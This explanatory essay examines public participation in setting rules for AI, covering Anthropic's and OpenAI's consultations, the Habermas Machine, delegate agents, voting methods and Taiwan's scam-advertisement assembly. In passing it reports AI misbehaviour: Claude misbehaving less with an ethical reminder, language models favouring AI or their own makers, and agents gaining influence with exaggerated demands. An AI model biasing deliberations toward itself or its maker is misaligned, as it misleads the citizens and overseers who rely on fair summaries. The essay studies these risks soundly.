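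Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes later discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" the constitution. The participants were invited experts rather than a cross-section of the public. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. This led Anthropic to test a tool that reminds Claude of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less often with the tool in several internal tests, though Anthropic doesn't yet know whether the reminder or the pause in the task made the difference.

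OpenAI can point to more, though still not much. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes, citing sources that include online forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. It doesn't say how many changes came from each. A developer's complaint and a ranking by a thousand people could both count as public feedback, but only the ranking comes from people OpenAI recruited for a range of backgrounds. The wording on political persuasion is the clearest case where a reader can trace participants' rankings to a particular sentence that OpenAI agreed to adopt.

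## Can AI help people deliberate about AI?

The Americans who voted on principles for Anthropic never discussed them with one another, and neither did the people who ranked answers for OpenAI. One reason to skip discussion is cost. An in-person deliberative poll needs trained facilitators, a venue and pay for participants, so even a well-funded one rarely has more than a few hundred participants, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*. Deliberation can also be slow. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* cites a public consultation in the United States on how to allocate donated kidneys that took 20 years. By comparison, OpenAI published at least three versions of its Model Spec between May 2024 and October 2025.

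Software already keeps time on Stanford's platform and sorts votes on Polis. Researchers at Google DeepMind have used AI for two larger tasks, writing down what a group agrees on and representing people who aren't there.

### A mediator that writes for the group

The Habermas Machine writes statements for a group. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British residents, usually in groups of five. The members never talk to each other. For each question, they go through these steps:

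1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts.
4. The software holds an election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats this until it has four statements, as *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains.
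5. The members rank the four themselves, and their votes pick a winner.
6. Each member writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to write new statements, and the members vote again. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Suppose five people discuss whether a companion chatbot may say "I care about you", and the machine has three drafts. Ban never allows the sentence, Free always allows it, and Choice allows it for adults who switch that style on. The second model predicts that two people will rank the drafts Ban, Choice, Free, two will rank them Free, Choice, Ban, and one will rank them Choice, Ban, Free. Choice wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, although only one person is expected to put it first.

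If the model wrongly predicted that the fifth person would put Ban ahead of Choice, Ban would win instead, and the group might never see the compromise. The predictions therefore need to be equally accurate for everyone. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that the predictions may be less accurate for people who don't write standard English.

### How well the mediator did

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators, using 439 participants in 75 groups. One randomly chosen member of each group learnt to write group statements and could earn a generous bonus for each one the others preferred. The others preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were not professionals and the test left out the critiques, so it shows only that the machine writes somewhat better statements than a briefly trained member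 of the public.

The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The critiques helped. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. Statements written with the critiques also beat statements written at the same stage without them, so the revised statement wasn't preferred just because it came later.

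Groups became less divided too. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. When 372 other people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement didn't change. However, groups converged about as much when they had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the mediation may matter more than the AI.

The results for minorities are mixed. In groups that disagreed, the minority averaged 29 per cent of the members. The researchers estimated from the wording that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching their share of the group, and that the revised ones gave them 0.36. But members' own views tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

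*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that high rankings can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model just found wording everyone could accept. Changes in people's positions suggest that some reconsidered, although participants reported no change of view after 60 per cent of discussions. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can also describe a disagreement the group recognises. Such a statement would be more useful to a chatbot company than a vague agreement that chatbots should be caring and honest.

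### Sending an agent instead

A mediator doesn't save participants much time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a way to avoid this work. An AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. Another AI, the Policy Writer, revises a draft policy as the agents debate.

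They first tried this on simulated people, played by a language model using invented life stories. In 1,000 discussions about rules for large groups of AI agents, the simulated people agreed so readily that every discussion ended as early as it could. Real people might not have agreed so fast. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that AI agents standing in for a human group agreed more than the humans had.

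Anthis and colleagues therefore changed the task to one with unavoidable trade-offs. The agents had to divide a budget among four priorities. On AI and the economy, for example, the priorities were growth, laws protecting human work, higher taxes on AI companies, and a universal basic income.

They ran 5,947 of these five-agent discussions and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person had wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group gave each priority 25 per cent, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the score is 100 - 20 = 80.

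Agents had more influence if they:

- wrote longer messages
- were less cooperative
- asked for specific percentages (exaggerated figures also helped, but less than honest ones)
- spoke later in each round
- ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than on one of the other four models, of which Mistral Large had the least influence.

It made no significant difference whether an agent relied on logic or on personal stories.

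A repeat with 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, shows how large most of these effects were. On average, the final budget scored 75.0 for people with an agent in the group, while budgets from groups in which they had no agent scored 68.8. Having an agent there was therefore worth about 6.2 points. These are the approximate gains from giving the agent an advantage:

| Advantage | Gain in points |
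|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Asking for specific percentages | 2.5 |
| Speaking last instead of first | 1.8 |

So telling an agent to write at length could help someone more than half as much as having an agent at all. People who knew this would have an unfair advantage over people who told their agent to be polite and brief. A convenor could prevent much of this advantage by giving every agent the same model and word limit, having all of them state percentages, and changing the speaking order each round.

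### What people thought of their agents

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 people in the United States, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order:

- **Single AI:** One model interviewed the person and wrote the budget by itself, also taking into account mock interviews with four simulated people.
- **Agent:** An agent interviewed the person and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents.
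- **Direct discussion:** The person took part in the discussion, with four AI agents.

Most preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The percentages come from two questionnaires that participants filled in after each process. The table shows the leads over the single AI in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread. The last two percentages are calculated from the published leads.

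| Measure | Agent's lead | Direct discussion's lead | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The 68 per cent is therefore the most favourable of three satisfaction results. The gaps are also modest, so closing most of one doesn't take a large improvement.

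The bigger limitation is that direct discussion didn't include any other people. The study only compares using an agent with arguing against four bots, which one participant found hard to keep up with. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among people, which they hadn't tried.

Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". But an agent can represent someone accurately and still keep them from hearing a reason to change their mind. If the man who had stopped ringing his brother told his story, it would go to the other members' agents first, and the members might never hear it.

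### When AI helps to word the verdict on AI

Using AI for these jobs raises a particular problem when the subject is AI, because the system being discussed helps write the conclusions about itself. In the study with 746 people, a Google model conducted the interviews, spoke for the participants and wrote the budgets. Some of those budgets concerned whether AI companies should pay higher taxes, or pay when criminals use their systems for cyberattacks, and Google has an interest in both questions.

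Anthis and colleagues don't report whether the budgets favoured AI companies' interests. They could check by comparing the share of each final budget allocated to taxes with the average share the members had wanted beforehand.

Human mediators can be biased too, but an organizer can look for one with no stake in AI, and different mediators will probably make different mistakes. If one model mediates for a thousand groups, it may be biased in the same way in all of them.

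Several experiments have found biases of this kind outside deliberation. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate salaries. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10 per cent, but actual salaries in these matched pairs differed by less than 3 per cent. AI also appeared in 75 per cent of the models' lists of advice on questions such as what to study or invest in, but this is weaker evidence of bias because AI may sometimes be a good recommendation.

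Models can also favour their own makers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) scored this bias from -1 to 1, where 1 means a model always favours its maker over other companies as much as possible. Models from xAI, which makes Grok, scored 0.15. In *Value Leakage* (2026), some models were more optimistic about a forecast of AI progress when the post they were judging tagged their own maker, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was less optimistic when the post tagged Google.

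No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI mediator favours AI. Tessler and colleagues checked for political bias in nine discussions among 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. They found no evidence that groups' views shifted in whichever direction the AI's statements leaned. But the topics included Brexit and prisons, and the closest to AI was the value of the internet.

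To test for this bias, researchers could ask human mediators and models from several companies to write statements based on the same set of opinions about regulating AI. People who didn't know who had written each statement could then judge whether it was more favorable to the industry than the opinions were.

### Principles for using it anyway

Enríquez and colleagues think AI should help people deliberate in ways that preserve their freedom to make up their own minds, encourage mutual respect, give everyone an equal chance to be heard, and add to what citizens do rather than replace it. They also distinguish AI that finds agreement among positions people have written, such as Polis, from AI that generates statements of agreement, such as the Habermas Machine. They consider the second kind riskier, and agents go further still by speaking for people. Anthis and colleagues likewise say that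 agents should amplify human input, not replace it, and suggest using them for discussions that most people could never join, such as those involving confidential information.

Sceptics argue that AI systems inevitably carry their makers' values into politics. Enríquez and colleagues reply that the choice is between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed to keep people scrolling, rather than between AI and no AI. This is a reasonable reply for a debate among a million people online, but it is less convincing for 40 people in a room, who can deliberate without AI. The members of the Swiss assembly chose to do so.

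Participants' approval isn't enough to show that a mediator is fair. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which people considered a chatbot unbiased if it agreed with them and biased if it disagreed, even though the chatbots were equally biased. People who already like AI might therefore not notice when a mediator favours it. The high fairness scores for agents are weak evidence against this risk.

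Using AI to facilitate a deliberation about AI might keep away some of the people with the strongest objections to it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A convenor could reduce this problem by also offering groups without AI and comparing their conclusions with those of the AI-facilitated groups.

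She could also check whether an AI summary gives more space to some ideas or groups of citizens than to others, as Reber (2025) suggests in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 written opinions and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority views.

Five people can easily check a statement against their own opinions, but a thousand can't read everything the others wrote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests dividing them into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among all of them. People could check the statements at each stage. A slight lean towards the AI industry might still go unnoticed at each stage and add up over all three, so the convenor should also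 compare the final statement with a random sample of the original opinions.

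## Who has to listen to the answers?

Suppose the convenor ends up with a fair and accurate account of what people want from a companion chatbot. The company or government that receives it can usually still ignore it. How much a public process can change depends on who holds four powers:

- choosing the question
- choosing the participants
- interpreting the answers
- acting on the result

The same company can choose the question, choose whom to ask, turn the answers into a rule and decide whether to adopt it. If it asks whether its chatbot should say "I care about you" or "I can listen", it has already decided to sell the chatbot. If it surveys only its own users, it will hear little from people who refuse to use the product. Somebody at the company then has to turn a thousand comments into a rule, which may be milder than the comments were. Managers can adopt, change or drop that rule.

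### Who held each power

| Process | Question | Participants | Interpretation | Action | Documented uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Assembly on AI risks, 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project | Collective Intelligence Project | Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI | A written reply, with no specific change |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | The researchers, though participants added statements | A survey company, using the researchers' criteria | The researchers | Anthropic | An experimental model and one principle on disability rights |
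| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | Meta and Stanford (exact division unknown) | Stanford and YouGov | Stanford | Meta | Unknown |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | The Belgian presidency, though members chose themes | The organisers, by lot | Members | EU institutions and governments | Unknown |
| Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements, 2024 | The government | The organisers, by lot | An AI system, with checks by participants and experts | The legislature | Two laws, by the convenor's account |
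| OpenAI's study of model answers, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers and models | OpenAI | New wording on political persuasion |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | The organisers, though members chose issues | The organisers, by lot | Members | Mostly Swiss authorities | Unknown |

"Unknown" means that there is no documented link between the process and a later decision, which doesn't prove that nobody used the results.

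The Swiss and Belgian members had the most control over what their reports said, but there is no record of what happened to their proposals. Participants in the company processes had much less control, yet two of those four processes led to a change that outsiders can identify. This is probably because the companies asked about things they could change themselves. Anthropic could add a principle on its own, while a Swiss tax on AI providers would need parliament's approval.

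### What OpenAI promised in 2023

The Alignment Assembly on AI risks is a good test of how much a company's promise matters, because OpenAI made one in advance. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) calls OpenAI a "committed audience", meaning that it would attend a discussion with some of the participants, consider the report and respond to it. OpenAI didn't promise to adopt any recommendations, explain why it rejected any or act by a certain date.

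In June 2023, 1,000 Americans who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". The website All Our Ideas showed them two endings at a time, and they picked the one that mattered more to them. They could also write their own. The software ranked the endings by how often they won.

The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 endings, and participants wrote the other 44, including all of the top five. If authorship had made no difference, the chance of participants taking all five places would have been about 1 in 330. The participants' newer endings may have had fewer votes, which makes extreme scores more likely, but the result still suggests that the organisers had missed some of what people cared about most. The top-ranked ending was that people should fully understand what AI models are and how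 they work, and should not rely too much on something they don't understand.

The organisers had planned to find out which risks researchers should test models for. Participants gave higher priority to oversight, public understanding and regulation, which testing a model can't provide. The organisers changed their recommendations in response, so the public partly changed the question. But they also removed statements that they "could not action on", such as a participant's view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. A company can act on that view by not releasing a product. Removing it made the list more useful to OpenAI but a less complete record of what people thought.

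The method also can't support the report's conclusion that participants "categorically reject" unregulated AI. The report bases this on statements in favour of unregulated AI coming last, which shows only that participants thought other things mattered more. A simple question about agreement would have shown how many opposed it.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* reports that more than 300 of the 1,000 participants wanted to take part in further conversations. Six of them met OpenAI. The organisers had contacted the first few people to express interest and checked that they were serious, so the six were not a representative sample. One said she used ChatGPT every day. She worried that people would lose the ability to form their own opinions, and saw herself "falling into that same trap".

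The report's six recommendations were for companies to monitor the effects of models after release, test for overreliance, show that they enforce their rules on misuse, share data on how people use their products, explain the technology in plain language, and create lasting forums for public input.

OpenAI kept its promise, but its reply is only two paragraphs long. In it, OpenAI agrees that overreliance needs more thorough evaluation, then mostly lists work already under way, including a document on GPT-4 it had published three months before voting began. It doesn't go through the six recommendations or say which it accepts. It commits in general terms to research and partnerships "aligned with the report's recommendations".

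Under the heading "Impact" in *AI Risk Prioritization*, the Citizens Foundation, which provided the website, mentions no change at OpenAI beyond this response. OpenAI has since measured some kinds of reliance, such as by estimating how many users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but nothing public seems to connect that work to the assembly.

A more useful promise would name the decision still open, set a date, and require the company to accept each recommendation or explain why not. OpenAI came closer to this in 2025, when it said it had adopted some of the changes its participants seemed to want, deferred others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. But before it saw the answers, it hadn't committed to responding this way.

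### Is public participation just publicity?

The sociologist Mona Sloane and three colleagues warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) against "participation-washing", in which companies use participation to make a product look fairer without giving participants any influence over it. They also pointed out that many people already participate in AI through their work or their data, often without recognition or pay. Bachmann and colleagues similarly object that people who solve picture puzzles on websites or write online reviews help improve AI systems but have no say in how companies design them.

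One reply is that a company can want good publicity and still learn something. The model that Anthropic trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests. But the documented changes, on disability rights and political content, seem to have cost the companies little. A company would provide stronger evidence against Sloane's criticism if it gave up something profitable because the public asked it to, such as an affectionate style that keeps lonely users coming back.

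Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and experts for *Going Public*, a 2023 paper on public participation at commercial AI labs. The interviewees generally thought participation could make AI more beneficial to society, but said it was expensive and scattered among separate teams. Some worried about exploiting participants. Companies also had little reason to be open about what they were doing, and it was hard to know whom to consult about a system that people could use for almost anything. Groves and colleagues concluded that participants had no power to make decisions and little lasting effect on the labs.

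Twelve interviews are a small sample, and companies have since run much larger exercises, but Rose (2026) gives a similar account in *Toward Representative AI Governance*. Rose, who worked at Meta when it began its forums with Stanford, recalls that many early attempts at public input were seen as "nice to have" and kept apart from the main decisions about AI. He expects this to change because public anxiety about AI has become a commercial risk. That would give companies a reason to consult people, though they could also respond with advertising.

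Cheaper methods address only some of these obstacles. An AI interviewer can talk to 80,000 people in a week, so cost no longer explains why a company doesn't ask the public. But being interviewed doesn't give participants a vote on the result. The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledged in 2023 that most public input processes, including its own, were advisory, depended on voluntary commitments and created little accountability.

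### Don't elected governments already do this?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks the demand for more participation is mistaken. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, he argues that democracies already have institutions for governing AI, so public processes about its design are largely redundant. Legislatures can ban a product, regulators can inspect it, and courts can award damages to the people it harms. He adds that broad participation takes a lot of time and money, which can lead to injustice, and that a public majority can overlook moral problems. He would rather make existing agencies and executives more democratic.

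Forty people chosen by lot have no mandate from voters, and voters can't remove them. This is a good argument against letting an assembly overrule a parliament. It is weaker against an assembly that advises a parliament, because elected politicians also need to know what people would want after thinking about an issue, and an election is a poor way to find out. For example, if somebody votes for a party because of its tax policy, politicians can't learn from that vote what the person thinks about companion chatbots.

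Legislation can also be slow and unstable. Rose notes that Colorado has since repealed and replaced the AI law that Stanford's participants discussed in October 2025. It is unclear whether the legislators paid any attention to the participants' views.

A company's rules raise a further difficulty for Himmelreich because they apply in many countries at once. Brazil's legislature can regulate what ChatGPT does in Brazil, but it has no vote on the defaults OpenAI chooses for the world. Brazilians who want different defaults must hope that OpenAI listens or that Brazil passes a law.

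Assemblies and officials could also divide the work, so that officials make the urgent decisions and citizens have some control over those decisions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there would be no time to deliberate. An assembly could also review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately.

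### People outside the sample

The Americans in the 2023 Alignment Assembly resembled the US population, but they couldn't represent ChatGPT's users in the rest of the world. OpenAI's 2025 study was more international, but it admitted only people who could read English, which OpenAI acknowledges biased the selection. Participants could explain their answers in their own language. Adding more English readers wouldn't show whether people who don't read English would have ranked the answers differently.

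The Collective Intelligence Project says online tools also leave out people who lack internet access or find the tools hard to use. It suggests that some questions should go to the people most affected instead of a representative national sample. For a companion chatbot, those people might include lonely users, their families and former users. But inviting only them would leave out neighbours who never chose to have the chatbot in their town.

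Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI's 2023 grant programme, replies in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that an imperfect start can be worth making. She points out that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. But women often waited more than a century for the correction, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. A company that consults only English speakers this year could at least commit to a date for consulting others and keep the affected rules open to change until then.

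More inclusive samples also bring out more disagreement. Landemore suggests reporting results by region instead of averaging them, since people in one region may care more about privacy and people in another about economic development. A company could then set different defaults for different regions. But she also cites an Economist investigation, which found that the apparent values of 25 AI models were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in 88 countries. If such models summarised the answers, they might erase some of the differences that a more inclusive sample had brought out.

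### Votes throughout development

Bachmann and colleagues want the public to have a say throughout development, and they turn to social choice theory for ways to do this. This branch of mathematics and economics studies how to combine people's preferences into one decision. It lets researchers state precisely what a fair method should do, then check whether a particular method does it.

Stages of AI development can be treated as standard problems in social choice theory. For example, people might choose a set of principles, which is multi-winner voting because several options win at once. They might divide a training budget among languages, which is portioning, the problem of dividing a fixed total. Or they might vote on whether a message contains a threat, which is epistemic voting because the votes are used to work out which answer is correct.

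The choice of method matters. Suppose 100 people vote on which five of ten principles a chatbot should follow. Sixty approve of the five about freedom, and the other forty approve of the five about protection. If the organisers pick the principles with the most votes, all five will be about freedom, and none of the principles the forty approved of will be chosen.

Proportional approval voting, a well-known method in social choice theory, gives a different result. Each person adds 1 point to a set for the first principle in it that they like, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The set with the highest total wins:

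- Five on freedom: 60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 137
- Four on freedom, one on protection: 60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) + 40 × 1 = 165
- Three on freedom, two on protection: 60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) + 40 × (1 + 1/2) = 170
- Two on freedom, three on protection: 60 × (1 + 1/2) + 40 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 163

The winning set matches the 60 to 40 split. Group-aware consensus, which Anthropic's 2023 project used, would give all ten principles zero (before smoothing), because each has no support in one of the groups. So a convenor who wants only principles that both groups accept needs a different method from one who wants each group to have its share. A proportional set may also contain principles that conflict, and someone still has to decide which comes first.

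Bachmann and colleagues recognise that some groups may deserve more weight than others on a given decision. They think the public should help decide those weights too, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advice, so that developers can't override people by citing technical reasons. But they don't propose a particular institution or test one. Their framework could be used to check whether a company combined people's votes fairly, but it doesn't give anyone the power to make the company hold the vote.

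### Taiwan's laws on scam advertisements

Taiwan has the best example of an assembly whose proposals became law. In 2024, scammers were running online advertisements with deepfakes of well-known people, including Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Audrey Tang, then the minister of digital affairs, wanted to stop the scams without censoring the internet.

As Tang describes it, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do. The organisers chose 447 people to match the population and had them deliberate online in groups of ten. A member had to convince the other nine before an idea could go forward. AI helped run the discussions but took no side.

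Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, lists three proposals:

- Label advertisements without a digital signature as probable scams.
- Make platforms liable for losses from deepfakes that people didn't ask to see.
- Slow down services that refuse to comply.

An AI system combined the groups' ideas on the same day, and 85 per cent of the assembly agreed with the result. According to a transcript on archive.tw (2025), the organisers read the proposals back to participants and experts, then took them to a legislature where no party had a majority. The assembly deliberated in March, and legislators passed a law on digital signatures in May and a law against fraud in July.

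The assembly had a much clearer route to action than the companies' processes did. Tang was a minister, the question was narrow, and most people dislike being cheated. But the account comes mainly from Tang, who convened the assembly. Judging how much the assembly contributed would require knowing what the government already planned to propose. Tang also describes the effect in different ways, as a fall in impersonation advertisements on the website and as essentially no such activity left by 2025 in the transcript.

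Passing a law doesn't guarantee results either. A separate Taiwanese law of 2023 lets election candidates ask the police to examine suspected deepfakes and then have platforms remove them. Lin (2026) reports in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* that nobody has reported a deepfake through this procedure in three years. Lin contrasts this with Taiwan's laws on sexual and scam deepfakes, so the scam law seems to be in use.

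An earlier Taiwanese process shows that an agreement may not last. In 2015, more than 900 people used Polis to discuss how the government should regulate Uber, which was competing with taxis. The Korean news site Pressian reports in *조롱만 하는 SNS?* that 95 per cent agreed that the government should use the opportunity to improve the taxi industry. Uber, taxi drivers and three ministries then discussed the results in a broadcast meeting, and the transport ministry promised to change the rules. A year later, Taiwan increased the fines for Uber drivers. Uber left the country for a time, and its drivers protested against the government.

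Rose credits Taiwan's reforms with raising citizens' trust from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020. Deliberation may have helped, but the country also changed government in that time, so the figures can't show how much.

### Who has promised to listen in 2026?

Several campaigns now want to connect public deliberation to international decisions about AI. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies presents one of the most developed plans. Davies asks the leaders of international meetings to create "docking points", places on the agenda where they would hear and consider the conclusions of deliberations around the world. Davies also asks funders to pay for local assemblies and for the staff and institutions to connect them to those meetings.

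The first such meeting was the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The campaign had sent written advice beforehand. Its supporters also helped coordinate a day of events in Geneva, and the Dialogue's co-chairs spoke at one session, according to the Global Network Initiative.

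On 31 July the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue. The Citizens' Track on AI website describes them as practical steps to support a citizens' track. The Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the campaign also hopes to be heard at an AI summit in Geneva that year.

No government seems to have agreed to provide a docking point. The campaign's website lists about 30 supporters, mostly charities, universities and campaign groups, and no national governments. CADE's account of the co-chairs' summary mentions engagement with "multistakeholder" groups, which usually means companies, researchers and charities. These groups may speak for many people, but they weren't chosen by lot, and their staff have usually already made up their minds.

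In spring 2026, 99 people in Britain spent a day discussing Scottish and British plans for AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that the participants want the UK government to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. The university also cites a 2025 survey in which 60 per cent of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The survey result shows dissatisfaction, but it doesn't establish that people want an assembly.

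The 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups as well as the wider public. They were interested parties, so their recommendation that randomly chosen citizens have more say isn't evidence of what the public wants, though their experience may make it more practical. The UK government doesn't appear to have replied to the recommendation.

Others want a global assembly. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that one was being set up but would begin with climate change. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes creating a Global AI Assembly and giving the public ownership stakes in powerful AI companies. Landemore would start with an online consultation through chatbots that already reach around a billion people, follow it with live online discussions, and end with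 national assemblies and a global one. She compares the resulting document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face consequences for ignoring.

In a later essay, Landemore and Tang argue that a global assembly could help companies and countries slow down AI development. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters will eat well if they all stay at their posts, but each may leave to catch a hare if he expects the others to leave. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing ahead is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Since 75 per cent of 4 is 3, a country should slow down only if it thinks the other is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. Inspectors could raise that confidence by checking what the companies are doing, and the assembly would be a neutral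 witness.

This gives an assembly without legal power something useful to do. But it works only if both governments trust the assembly, and each might suspect that the other had influenced the members or the briefing. It also assumes that both countries prefer a shared slowdown to winning the race. If one would rather win, it has more reason to race if it knows the other will slow down.

No government appears to have committed to act on, or even reply to, the results of three of the 2026 proposals: the Citizens' Track, the Edinburgh assembly and a global assembly on AI. By contrast, Bermuda's government has promised to publish its response to an ordinary public consultation on AI that opens in January 2027, according to bbc.bm's *Government seeks public input on AI policy*. Anyone there can comment on subjects such as automated decisions and the copying of people's faces and voices, though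 those who do may not resemble the population.
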